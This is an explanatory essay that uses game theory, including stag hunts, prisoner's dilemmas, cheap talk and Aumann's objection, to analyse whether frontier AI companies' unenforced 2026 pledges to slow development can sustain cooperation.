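# Stag Hunt or Prisoner's Dilemma: Which Game Frontier AI Developers Are Playing, and What Their Unenforced Pledges Can Do

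## The two games and the rivalry they are used to describe

In 2026, several companies that build the most capable AI systems said they would develop them more slowly if their competitors did too. No law or contract obliges them to. Anthropic stated the condition most plainly in June, writing that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reads this as a market leader's offer to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors halt theirs. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that by September the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, within nine hours of one another. Can unenforced promises like these change what the companies do?

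Which game AI developers are playing depends on what a company would do if it believed its rivals' promises. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers two standard models. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that expects its rival to slow down does better by speeding up, while in a stag hunt it does better by slowing down too. Commentators disagree about which model describes AI development. An Axios article is headlined *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, while an online essay by a philosophy teacher is titled *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

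A binding contract would make the disagreement matter less, but American companies cannot easily sign one. Under antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to restrict output is illegal whatever their reasons, and a court could treat a joint pause as such an agreement. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause hold (commitment, notification, verification, consequences for cheating) are also evidence of an illegal agreement. A company's lawyers would object least to a promise without those features.

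### The players and what they choose between

Nearly every account of the race includes five American companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. All five, or their parent companies, signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The sixth signatory, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, was Nvidia, which sells chips to the others. No Chinese developer signed, and the Accord did not cover everyone who publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Axios names both Chinese developers and open-weight models as obstacles, reporting that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where open-weight models are closing the gap.

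Sometimes the players are countries. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes "each company—and country" as being under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The economists Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The distinction between firms and countries matters because two American firms may face one game between themselves while the American and Chinese governments face another.

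"Cooperate" and "defect" are labels for a player's two options, and people use them for different actions. The most drastic way to cooperate is to pause, or stop developing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, asks for less. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he says that this pacing does not mean "halting model training or technical progress". Fudenberg and Koh's model puts these options on one scale. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between zero, which is pausing, and one, which is racing. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a constant speed between the two. A firm that moves along with the threshold is pacing, because its capabilities advance only as fast as safety work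 can keep up.

Cooperating can also mean keeping a safeguard that a hurried rival would drop, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, or it can mean a delay. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Observer's opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) would delay releases instead. It compares AI models with new drugs and calls for companies to keep pushing the frontier at full speed but to test each model thoroughly before releasing it, so a company could cooperate by Observer's standard while still racing by Amodei's.

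### Four payoffs, two games

Two laboratories, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. A's payoff is R (the "reward") if both cooperate, P (the "punishment") if both defect, T (the "temptation") if only A defects, and S (the "sucker's payoff") if only A cooperates. In this example, R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and B's payoffs mirror A's. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
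|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to cooperate, it cooperates, because it gets 4 rather than 3. If it expects B to defect, it defects, because it gets 2 rather than 0. A game with R > T, P > S and R > P is called a stag hunt, or assurance game. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

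Now raise T from 3 to 5 and leave everything else as it was.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 against 4) or defects (2 against 0). Defection is therefore dominant, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. In a prisoner's dilemma it is dominant for both players, so both defect, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The ordering is T > R > P > S.

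An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both players defect. The stag hunt has two if players do not randomise, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. Two laboratories racing each other may therefore be stuck in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, where their conduct would look the same from the outside as in a prisoner's dilemma.

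For AI developers, T is the value of racing ahead while the rival holds back. The racer gains customers and a technical lead but also runs a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt it along with everyone else. That risk outweighs the lead if T is 3, but not if T is 5. Which game the developers are playing depends on how T compares with R, and popular accounts of the race tend to leave that comparison out. Axios explains its "classic prisoner's dilemma" by saying that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but that any laboratory or country that slows alone risks defeat. This means that R > P and that S is bad, which is true in both tables. The employees' complaint about pressure "not to unilaterally slow" has the same gap, because slowing down alone is a losing move in a stag hunt too.

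An older definition also covers both games. Askell and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes that defecting is in its interest. That belief is correct in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the others do, but in a stag hunt it is correct only for someone who expects the others to defect.

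The same rivalry can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on which choice the payoff table describes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb costs 1, and a country that has one can take 2 from a country that has none. If neither country builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. If both build, each gets −1. So T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The choice of whether to use the bombs is a stag hunt once each side can retaliate after an attack. Peace is worth 0, a first strike that draws retaliation −2, a mutual exchange −4, and being struck while holding fire −5.

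### How sure is sure enough

The ranking of the payoffs alone determines whether a game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to reject it, warns against putting much weight on the particular numbers in its tables. In a stag hunt, though, the sizes of the payoffs also determine how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice.

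Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's cooperating. With the numbers in the first table, cooperating gives A an average of 4p, and defecting gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Cooperating is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means when p is above 2/3. In general this critical probability is

(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The numerator is what A loses by trusting a defector, and R − T is what it loses by failing to trust a cooperator. In the example, a laboratory that thinks its rival is equally likely to cooperate or defect will defect, because defecting is worth 2.5 to it on average and cooperating is worth 2. Both laboratories can therefore end up defecting even though both prefer mutual cooperation and neither wants to exploit the other. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who worked out the theory, called an equilibrium like this mutual defection risk dominant.

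The formula also separates two worries that people often confuse. Suppose losing the race is much worse than in the table, with S at −6 instead of 0. The game is still a stag hunt because R still exceeds T, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is right that making losing worse never turns one game into the other. But the critical probability rises from 2/3 to 8/9. Raising T has a similar effect before it changes the game. With S back at 0 and T at 3.9, the critical probability is about 95 per cent, so cooperation in a stag hunt this close to the border is hardly easier than in a prisoner's dilemma.

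Suspicion can lead both laboratories to defect even if both have the payoffs of the first table. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B has the payoffs of the second table. A laboratory with those payoffs always defects, so A can put the chance of B cooperating at no more than 60 per cent, which is too low for A to cooperate. B may have the payoffs of the first table, but if it can follow A's reasoning, it will defect as well. Observer reports that China has voiced roughly this kind of doubt about the American calls for a slowdown, which it suspects are a coordinated effort to keep it from catching up.

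Cooperation is harder still with more players. If cooperating is worthwhile only when every rival cooperates, the payoffs are otherwise unchanged, and a laboratory judges each rival independently, then one of the five American companies has to be about 90 per cent sure that each of the other four will cooperate. Adding a single Chinese developer raises the figure to 92 per cent. Requiring every rival to cooperate is a severe assumption, since a slowdown might still be worth something if one developer ignored it, but it shows why a two-player table overstates the prospects for cooperation across an industry.

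The other two games in the set are deadlock and harmony. In deadlock, both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, as they would in the second table if R were 1. In harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other player does, as it would be in the first table if S were 3. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses single-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which form a deadlock unless one counts the risk of disaster that builds up over the race.

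A company can face different games over different actions. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, as a company would if it saw the game as harmony or expected to be copied. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to adopt the idea, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If he means that even a joint pause would be worse than careful development, and if his rivals agree, then stopping is a deadlock and no promise to stop will help. That reading seems to conflict with Anthropic's own statement in June, and he may mean only a long or one-sided pause.

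### Promises that nobody enforces

In game theory, cheap talk is any message that is free to send and binds nobody. An unenforced pledge, such as the White House Accord, is a promise that no court, regulator or contract will enforce. A conditional pledge, such as Anthropic's in June, is a promise whose content depends on what rivals do. The six-week delay is none of these, because it is an act and requires giving something up.

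Real pledges are seldom pure cheap talk. A company that breaks one may lose staff or customers, and even making one carries some risk. The Center for AI Safety, for example, reports a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Treating the pledges as cheap talk is still the fair way to start, because it assumes they get no support from outside the game.

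The claim to test is that talk can secure cooperation in a stag hunt, where a player who is believed has reason to keep its word, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where that player has reason to break it. The stag hunt in the first table complicates this claim because T is larger than P. Each laboratory therefore wants the other to cooperate even when it plans to defect itself, and it would make the same promise either way. This kind of game is called Aumann's stag hunt, after the game theorist Robert Aumann.

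The "one-shot" condition also matters, because companies that meet again over every new model can punish a broken promise. Askell and colleagues note that the threat of retaliation may make the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like those of a stag hunt. They add that whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt, so a company that is unsure which game it is in can prepare for the prisoner's dilemma, the harder of the two, without being less prepared for a stag hunt.

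## What game theory says about promises nobody enforces

Suppose a laboratory announces that it will slow down, and its rivals know that nobody will punish it for lying. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that the rivals have grounds to believe the announcement if misleading them into a bad choice would hurt the laboratory too. Listeners act on what they hear, so even an unenforced message can affect what its sender ends up with. Farrell and Rabin therefore reject the view, held by some economists, that such messages give senders no reason to be truthful and should be ignored. They also reject other economists' assumption that players who can talk will reach the best equilibrium available.

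### Two tests of a message

Farrell and Rabin explain credibility with an example about dinner. Susan and Roberto are driving separately and want to eat together. Meeting at any one of three good restaurants is worth 3 to each of them, meeting at a poorer one is worth 1, and going to different places is worth nothing. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects him to drive there, so she wants to go there herself. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing, because the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. Susan's message is also self-signalling, meaning she wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true. If she were going elsewhere, sending him to Eatery 2 would leave her eating alone. A message with both properties, they write, "seems highly credible".

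Suppose laboratory A promises laboratory B that it will cooperate. In the stag hunt from the previous section, where R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, B does best by cooperating if it believes the promise. A expects this and keeps its word, because it gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is 5, so B's best reply to a cooperator is to defect. A expects that, so it gets 0 by keeping its word and 2 by breaking it. Even if A expected B to cooperate, it would get 5 by breaking its word and only 4 by keeping it. Farrell and Rabin ask whether two players can talk their way out of a prisoner's dilemma and answer, "Clearly not." An unenforced promise can sustain mutual cooperation only if R is at least as large as T.

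A promise can be self-committing and still not bring about mutual cooperation. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, give the example of chicken, a game in which the worst outcome is for both players to defect, with payoffs T = 80, R = 70, S = 50 and P = 40. If B believes that A will cooperate, B defects and gets 80. A then keeps its promise, because it gets 50 by cooperating and only 40 by defecting, and B exploits it. A laboratory that feared a two-way race more than losing would be in this position.

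The second test is whether the promise is self-signalling. A laboratory that plans to defect gets T if its rival believes its promise and P if not, so the promise passes only if T is no larger than P. With R still at 4, P at 2 and S at 0, the results depend on T as follows.

| Value of T | Game | Is "I will cooperate" self-committing? | Is it self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | Stag hunt | Yes | Yes |
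| Between 2 and 4 | Aumann's stag hunt | Yes | No |
| Above 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

The top row fits Rousseau's hunters, if a man chasing a hare does equally well whatever the others do. Duffy and Feltovich's own stag hunt also fits it, with T and P both at 55. The row fits AI developers badly, because T could be as low as P only if a laboratory that kept racing gained nothing when its rival slowed down. Such a laboratory would gain customers and a lead, and it would probably face a lower risk of disaster with one fewer company racing. If the developers are in a stag hunt at all, it is almost certainly Aumann's.

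### Aumann's objection

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that promises to cooperate are worthless in such a game, even though each player would keep its promise if it expected the other to rely on it. In his example R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. Farrell and Rabin retell it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts rabbits, she gets 8 because she has no competition, and the other gets nothing. The critical probability is 7 / (7 + 1), so Artemis should hunt stag only if she is at least 87.5 per cent sure that Calliope will.

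If Artemis says she plans to hunt stag, Calliope learns nothing, because Artemis gains from being believed whether she is telling the truth (her payoff rises from 0 to 9) or really going after rabbits (it rises from 7 to 8). Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, summarize the listener's reasoning as "He would say that anyway." Aumann concluded, in a passage that Charness (2000) quotes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

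Suppose Calliope starts out thinking that Artemis is equally likely to hunt stag or rabbits. If Artemis always says she will hunt stag, even when she plans to hunt rabbits, her message doesn't change Calliope's estimate. Calliope then expects 4.5 from hunting stag and 7.5 from hunting rabbits, so she hunts rabbits. She would hunt stag only if the message made her at least 87.5 per cent sure that Artemis would too, which requires that Artemis lie no more than one time in seven when she plans to hunt rabbits.

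Aumann's objection changed at least one theorist's mind about which equilibrium rational players would choose. Harsanyi and Selten's theory gave priority to the equilibrium that both players prefer, although they had warned, with Aumann's argument in view, that "free communication among the players in itself may not help". Charness reports that by 1995 Harsanyi had dropped that priority because of Aumann's arguments and relied on risk dominance alone, which, with Aumann's payoffs, selects the equilibrium in which both players hunt rabbits.

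The force of Aumann's objection depends on the critical probability. Charness cites an example from the economist Andreas Blume that raises S from 0 to 6.9 and keeps Aumann's other payoffs. T still exceeds P, so a promise to hunt stag is still not self-signalling. But the critical probability falls from 7/8 to 1/11, and a player who thinks the other equally likely to do either will hunt stag without hearing any promise. Promises matter most when a player who hunts stag alone does badly, which is also when Aumann's objection makes them hardest to rely on.

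### Replies to Aumann

Joseph Farrell answered the objection in 1988, before Aumann's chapter appeared in print. He thought it "compelling" if a player chooses its action first and its message afterwards, since an Artemis who has settled on rabbits will say whatever serves her. But if she speaks first and decides later, her message can affect her choice. Once she is sure enough that Calliope has believed her, she does better by hunting stag, which gets her 9 rather than 8. Calliope can work this out, so she has a reason to believe the promise.

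The reasoning is circular. Artemis keeps her promise if she expects Calliope to believe it, and Calliope believes it if she thinks Artemis expects to be believed. If they both expect disbelief, they both hunt rabbits, and neither has made a mistake. Farrell claimed only that this case is "rather unclear". Charness thinks Farrell's view and Aumann's are both consistent, and that what the players believe about each other determines which is right.

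For an AI company, Farrell's distinction is between pledging before it has settled its development plans and pledging afterwards. A company that endorses a slower pace after committing computing power and staff to its next model is like Artemis after she has chosen to hunt rabbits. Rivals usually cannot see a company's plans, so they cannot tell whether Aumann's objection applies to its pledge.

Farrell and Rabin accept "the force of Aumann's argument" but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to help the two hunters cooperate. They support this with a comparison to price-fixing rather than a proof. One of two competing firms says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms will meet again often enough to punish cheating, restraint can be an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because a firm that means to cheat also wants its competitor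 to cut output. By Aumann's reasoning such talk should be harmless, yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law. The comparison suits AI companies, whose lawyers worry about the same law, but it is only indirect evidence because the price-fixers can retaliate later, while the hunters meet only once.

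Another reply is that lying may slightly reduce the liar's own payoff. Charness cites work by Sjaak Hurkens on messages that reduce their sender's payoff. Hurkens concluded that when only one player can send a message, that player must get its preferred outcome, however small the reduction. Charness infers that if people dislike lying even slightly, a promise should lead both players to hunt stag. This defense of promises drops the assumption that talk has no direct effect on payoffs. Laboratory tests of Aumann's claim, including those by Clark and colleagues and by Charness, have not settled the dispute.

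### When the rival's payoffs are private

The previous section showed that a laboratory with stag-hunt payoffs will defect if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) shows that a much smaller doubt can destroy cooperation if players' payoffs differ by degrees.

In their model, two countries each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. Building costs a country c, and a country that builds alone also gains µ, the value of being ahead. A country that does not build while the other does loses d. In the report's notation, R = 0, T = µ − c, P = −c and S = −d. Each country knows its own cost but not the other's, and d is larger than any possible cost, so a country that is sure the other will build builds too. A country has the payoffs of a stag hunt if its cost is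 above µ and those of a prisoner's dilemma if its cost is below µ. T is always larger than P by µ, so every stag hunt in the model is Aumann's.

Suppose d is 10, µ is 0.4, and each country's cost of building is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. There is then a 5 per cent chance that a country has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs and always builds. A country whose cost is slightly above 0.4 would rather that nobody built, but it gives up very little by building, so a 5 per cent chance of losing 10 is enough to make it build too. This raises the chance that a country builds to 11 per cent, which makes building worthwhile at somewhat higher costs. Repeating this reasoning raises the chance to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Both countries therefore build, even though there is a 95 per cent chance that a given country would most like neither to build.

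Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this spiral the multiplier condition. It requires F(c) × d to be at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the probability that a country's cost is below c. The condition holds when costs are spread evenly, as in the example. It fails when low costs are rare enough, because the fear then reaches too few countries to keep growing. It also fails when each country has a fairly precise idea of the other's cost. The spiral needs mutual distrust, so it cannot start if everyone knows one country's preferences. If the same is true for AI, a laboratory could do more by making its motives easy to check than by repeating that it would like to slow down.

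Baliga and Sjöström then let both countries announce "Hawk" or "Dove" simultaneously before deciding whether to build. Aumann's objection seems to apply in full, because every country wants the other not to build, whatever it plans itself. But the announcements can still work if the countries with the lowest and the highest costs send the same message. Under the obvious arrangement, in which countries with low costs say Hawk and the rest say Dove, Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain.

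| Cost of building | Message | What the country then does |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ("very tough"), including all prisoner's-dilemma payoffs | Dove | Builds |
| Fairly low ("fairly tough") | Hawk | Builds, unless the other also said Hawk |
| Higher ("normal") | Dove | Builds only if the other said Hawk |

A normal country says Dove because saying Hawk would involve it in more arms races. A very tough country says Dove to keep its rival unarmed. A fairly tough country cares most about matching what the other does, and it says Hawk because that removes the uncertainty: neither country builds if both say Hawk, and both build if only one does. Fear spreads from very tough countries to normal ones through the fairly tough ones. Once the fairly tough have identified themselves by saying Hawk, a normal country that hears "Dove" faces either another normal country or a very tough one, and if very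 tough ones are rare enough, it takes the risk of not building.

In the example with d = 10 and µ = 0.4, Baliga and Sjöström's equations have a solution in which both countries refrain from building 44 per cent of the time, which never happens when they cannot talk. Both build 32 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, a very tough country builds against a normal one that trusted it. If µ falls to 0.04, meaning only one country in 200 has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, both refrain 73 per cent of the time. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this figure can get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent if µ is small enough, though in the example it rises slowly as µ falls.

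In any equilibrium of Baliga and Sjöström's model where talk sometimes prevents the race, a country with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs sometimes arms alone against a peaceful one, because it would never admit to having those payoffs. Their historical example is the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. The British decided that trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he did not intend to keep the agreement. They suggest the test ban treaty of 1963 as a case where both sides were sincere.

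The result also depends on µ being small. Baliga and Sjöström say that if striking first brings a large advantage, the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma and their findings about talk no longer apply. For AI developers, µ is how much more a company gains from racing when its rival holds back than when its rival races too. Anyone who thinks the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system will win nearly everything thinks µ is large. Saying "Dove" is also informative only because some countries say "Hawk". If every laboratory endorses a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported of the four biggest, the endorsements do not help anyone tell the laboratories apart.

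### What talk can and cannot change

When a game has more than one equilibrium, talk can help the players reach the better one but cannot guarantee it. Players can always treat messages as noise, and if everyone does, nobody has a reason to choose words carefully. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with free messages has one. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd for people who share a language, since they start from what the words ordinarily mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message.

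Players may also disagree about which equilibrium to choose. Farrell and Rabin use the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each sincerely announces a different plan, they still have not coordinated. AI companies that all prefer a joint slowdown to a race could get stuck in the same way if the leader wants to slow down now and the others want to catch up first. Farrell and Rabin conclude that even unlimited talk does not reliably produce an efficient outcome, because bargaining can use up much of what the players would gain.

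Talk can reveal what kind of player the speaker is if the speaker's interests allow it. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one and does not know how able an applicant is. If the applicant would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth and the employer believes her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, she can still convey something vague but true. A laboratory that tells its rivals how much it fears a disaster is often close to the second case, because it would like them to hold back whether or not it is afraid.

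Talk cannot change payoffs, but payoffs may include more than money. Farrell and Rabin note that in experiments with moderate stakes, people often treat a prisoner's dilemma as a coordination game, as if each wanted to cooperate as long as the other did. If the satisfaction of cooperating makes R larger than T for them, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise can work.

A penalty for breaking a promise does change the payoffs. Suppose both laboratories in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section have promised to cooperate, and a laboratory that breaks its promise loses staff or customers, which lowers its payoff by k. Defecting then yields 5 − k if the rival cooperates and 2 − k if it defects, while cooperating still yields 4 if the rival cooperates and 0 if it defects. If k is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If k is between 1 and 2, it is a stag hunt with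 a critical probability of 2 − k, so for cooperation to be the better choice, a laboratory must be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate when k is 1.1, and more than 50 per cent sure when k is 1.5. If k is above 2, keeping the promise is best whatever the rival does.

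## One-shot models of the AI race and the point where one game becomes the other

A penalty for breaking promises can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Fear of a catastrophe can do the same without anyone having to enforce it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) and the August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* both model how much fear is enough. Their titles contradict each other, but each model contains both games, and the two sets of payoffs have the same structure.

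### Two countries and one prize

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI built by its rival. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance drops to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from a possible catastrophe such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

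Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x whatever its rival does, and being first is worth A − B more than being second, so the expected gain is always (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival is holding back, accelerating brings on a cost of c that neither country would otherwise have incurred. If the rival is already accelerating, both incur c anyway, so joining in adds no cost. P is therefore always larger than S, but T is larger than R only if the gain exceeds c, in which case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the gain, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, more precisely a stag hunt.

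Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the game changes where c passes 16.

| | Formula | c = 10 | c = 20 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| T | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 56 | 36 |
| P | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| S | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 24 | 4 |
| Game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Critical probability | | None | 0.8 | 0.4 |

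Abraham and colleagues do not calculate the critical probabilities, but these follow from the payoffs. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, accelerating gains it 16 and loses it p × c on average, so holding back is better when p is above 16/c. At c = 17, a country has to be about 94 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to accelerate or hold back, it will hold back only when c is above 32, twice the gain.

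Abraham and colleagues put no numbers on A, B, x or c, so the RAND model does not show whether their paper's title is right. They advise policymakers that if the United States and China both think the first-mover advantage outweighs the risk, attempts to coordinate on the baseline pace will probably fail. If both think the reverse, and each knows that the other does, cooperation becomes possible, but Abraham and colleagues expect it to require ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

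### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The essay's model replaces the single cost c with a probability. Its players, which can be countries or companies, decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing happens and each gets 0. Anyone who builds first and keeps control of the result gains W, and the other side loses the same amount. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides suffer a loss of D. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* therefore has these payoffs:

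- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD

T equals R when (1 − q)W = qD, which gives

q = W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is below this value and a stag hunt when it is above. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 per cent. The essay answers an online commentator, Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, the threshold is as high as 50 per cent only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

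The essay compares this with the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that the chance was tiny. If the chance had been large enough, an agreement not to build the bomb would have been a stag hunt.

The switch point then depends on how D compares with W, and one reader of the essay objected that W may be enormous for the people making the decision. A company head who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see W as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. If W is twice D, the switch comes at 67 per cent. The author replied that government leaders do not take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might.

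The essay also calls an agreement feasible as soon as q passes the switching point, though it notes that verification and assurance are the hard part. Under its payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if the probability that the rival will cooperate is at least (1 − q)W / (qD), which is 100 per cent at the switching point. With D nine times W, that point is q = 10 per cent, so a company whose chief executive puts the risk at exactly 10 per cent would have to be certain of its rival. The required probability falls to 81 per cent when q is 12 per cent, 63 per cent when q is 15 per cent, and 50 per cent only when q reaches about 18 per cent, nearly twice the switching point.

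### Why talk is hard in both models

The two models are the same game when written in terms of g, the expected gain from racing, and c, the expected loss from catastrophe. In the RAND model g is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and in the essay it is (1 − q)W, while c is qD. In both, T − P = g and P − S = g. A stag hunt requires P to exceed S, so g must be positive, and then T exceeds P as well. Neither Abraham and colleagues nor the essay compares T with P, but the payoffs imply that every stag hunt in either model is of Aumann's kind, in which a player wants its pledge to cooperate to be believed even when it means to defect.

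With c = 20, a rival that initially thinks a country is equally likely to accelerate or keep the baseline pace can rely on a promise of the baseline pace only if countries that plan to accelerate make that promise no more than one time in four. With c = 40, the same rival holds back even without a promise. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, reaches a similar view without using payoffs. She suggests that signals of cooperative intent could stabilise risky cooperation among AI companies, but holds that statements of ethical commitment cannot do so on their own, because they must reliably accompany ethical conduct.

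Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, in which announcements work even though every country wants its rival disarmed, is of limited help here. It requires the advantage of arming alone to be small compared with the harm of being caught unarmed, but in the AI models a single number, g, sets both. When g is small relative to c, the critical probability is also small, so developers have little fear for announcements to reduce.

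### Who pays for the catastrophe

Both models assume that a catastrophe hurts everyone equally and that a single racer is enough to create the full risk. Without these assumptions, the game can stop being a stag hunt.

Suppose first that only the countries that accelerate bear c. With c = 20, a country that holds back against a racer gets 44 instead of 24, which is more than the 40 it gets by racing too. Holding back is best whatever the rival does, so the game is harmony. With c = 10 it is still a prisoner's dilemma. No value of c gives a stag hunt, because when a player bears only its own risk, whether it should race does not depend on what others do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gave its players private risk of this kind. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety earn 59 each, and two who never do earn an average of 68 each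 times the chance of avoiding ruin, so mutual safety is better once the chance of ruin passes 13 per cent.

Suppose instead that everyone shares the cost but each racer adds to it. If one racer costs each country 20 and two racers cost each 40, the payoffs are R = 60, T = 56, S = 24 and P = 20, which is harmony again. With costs of 10 and 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With 10 and 30, it is chicken, which Abraham and colleagues dismiss as unrealistic for a model where the cost is fixed. The game is a stag hunt only if the first racer adds more than g to the cost and the second adds less than g. This fits the fear that whoever first builds superintelligence will lose control of it, but it fits poorly with harms that accumulate, such as cyberattacks carried out with each company's models, so the same companies could be in a stag hunt over one danger and a prisoner's dilemma over another.

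The essay assumes that the first superintelligence defeats or prevents all later ones, so only the winner's system can go wrong. Its author concedes in the comments that if a loser's system could also cause doom, then for higher values of q, holding back would be best whatever the rival did. This range can be large. If D is nine times W and any uncontrolled system is enough for catastrophe, a second builder adds so much risk that the game is a stag hunt only when q is between 10 and 11 per cent. Above 11 per cent, each developer does best to hold back even without a promise from the other.

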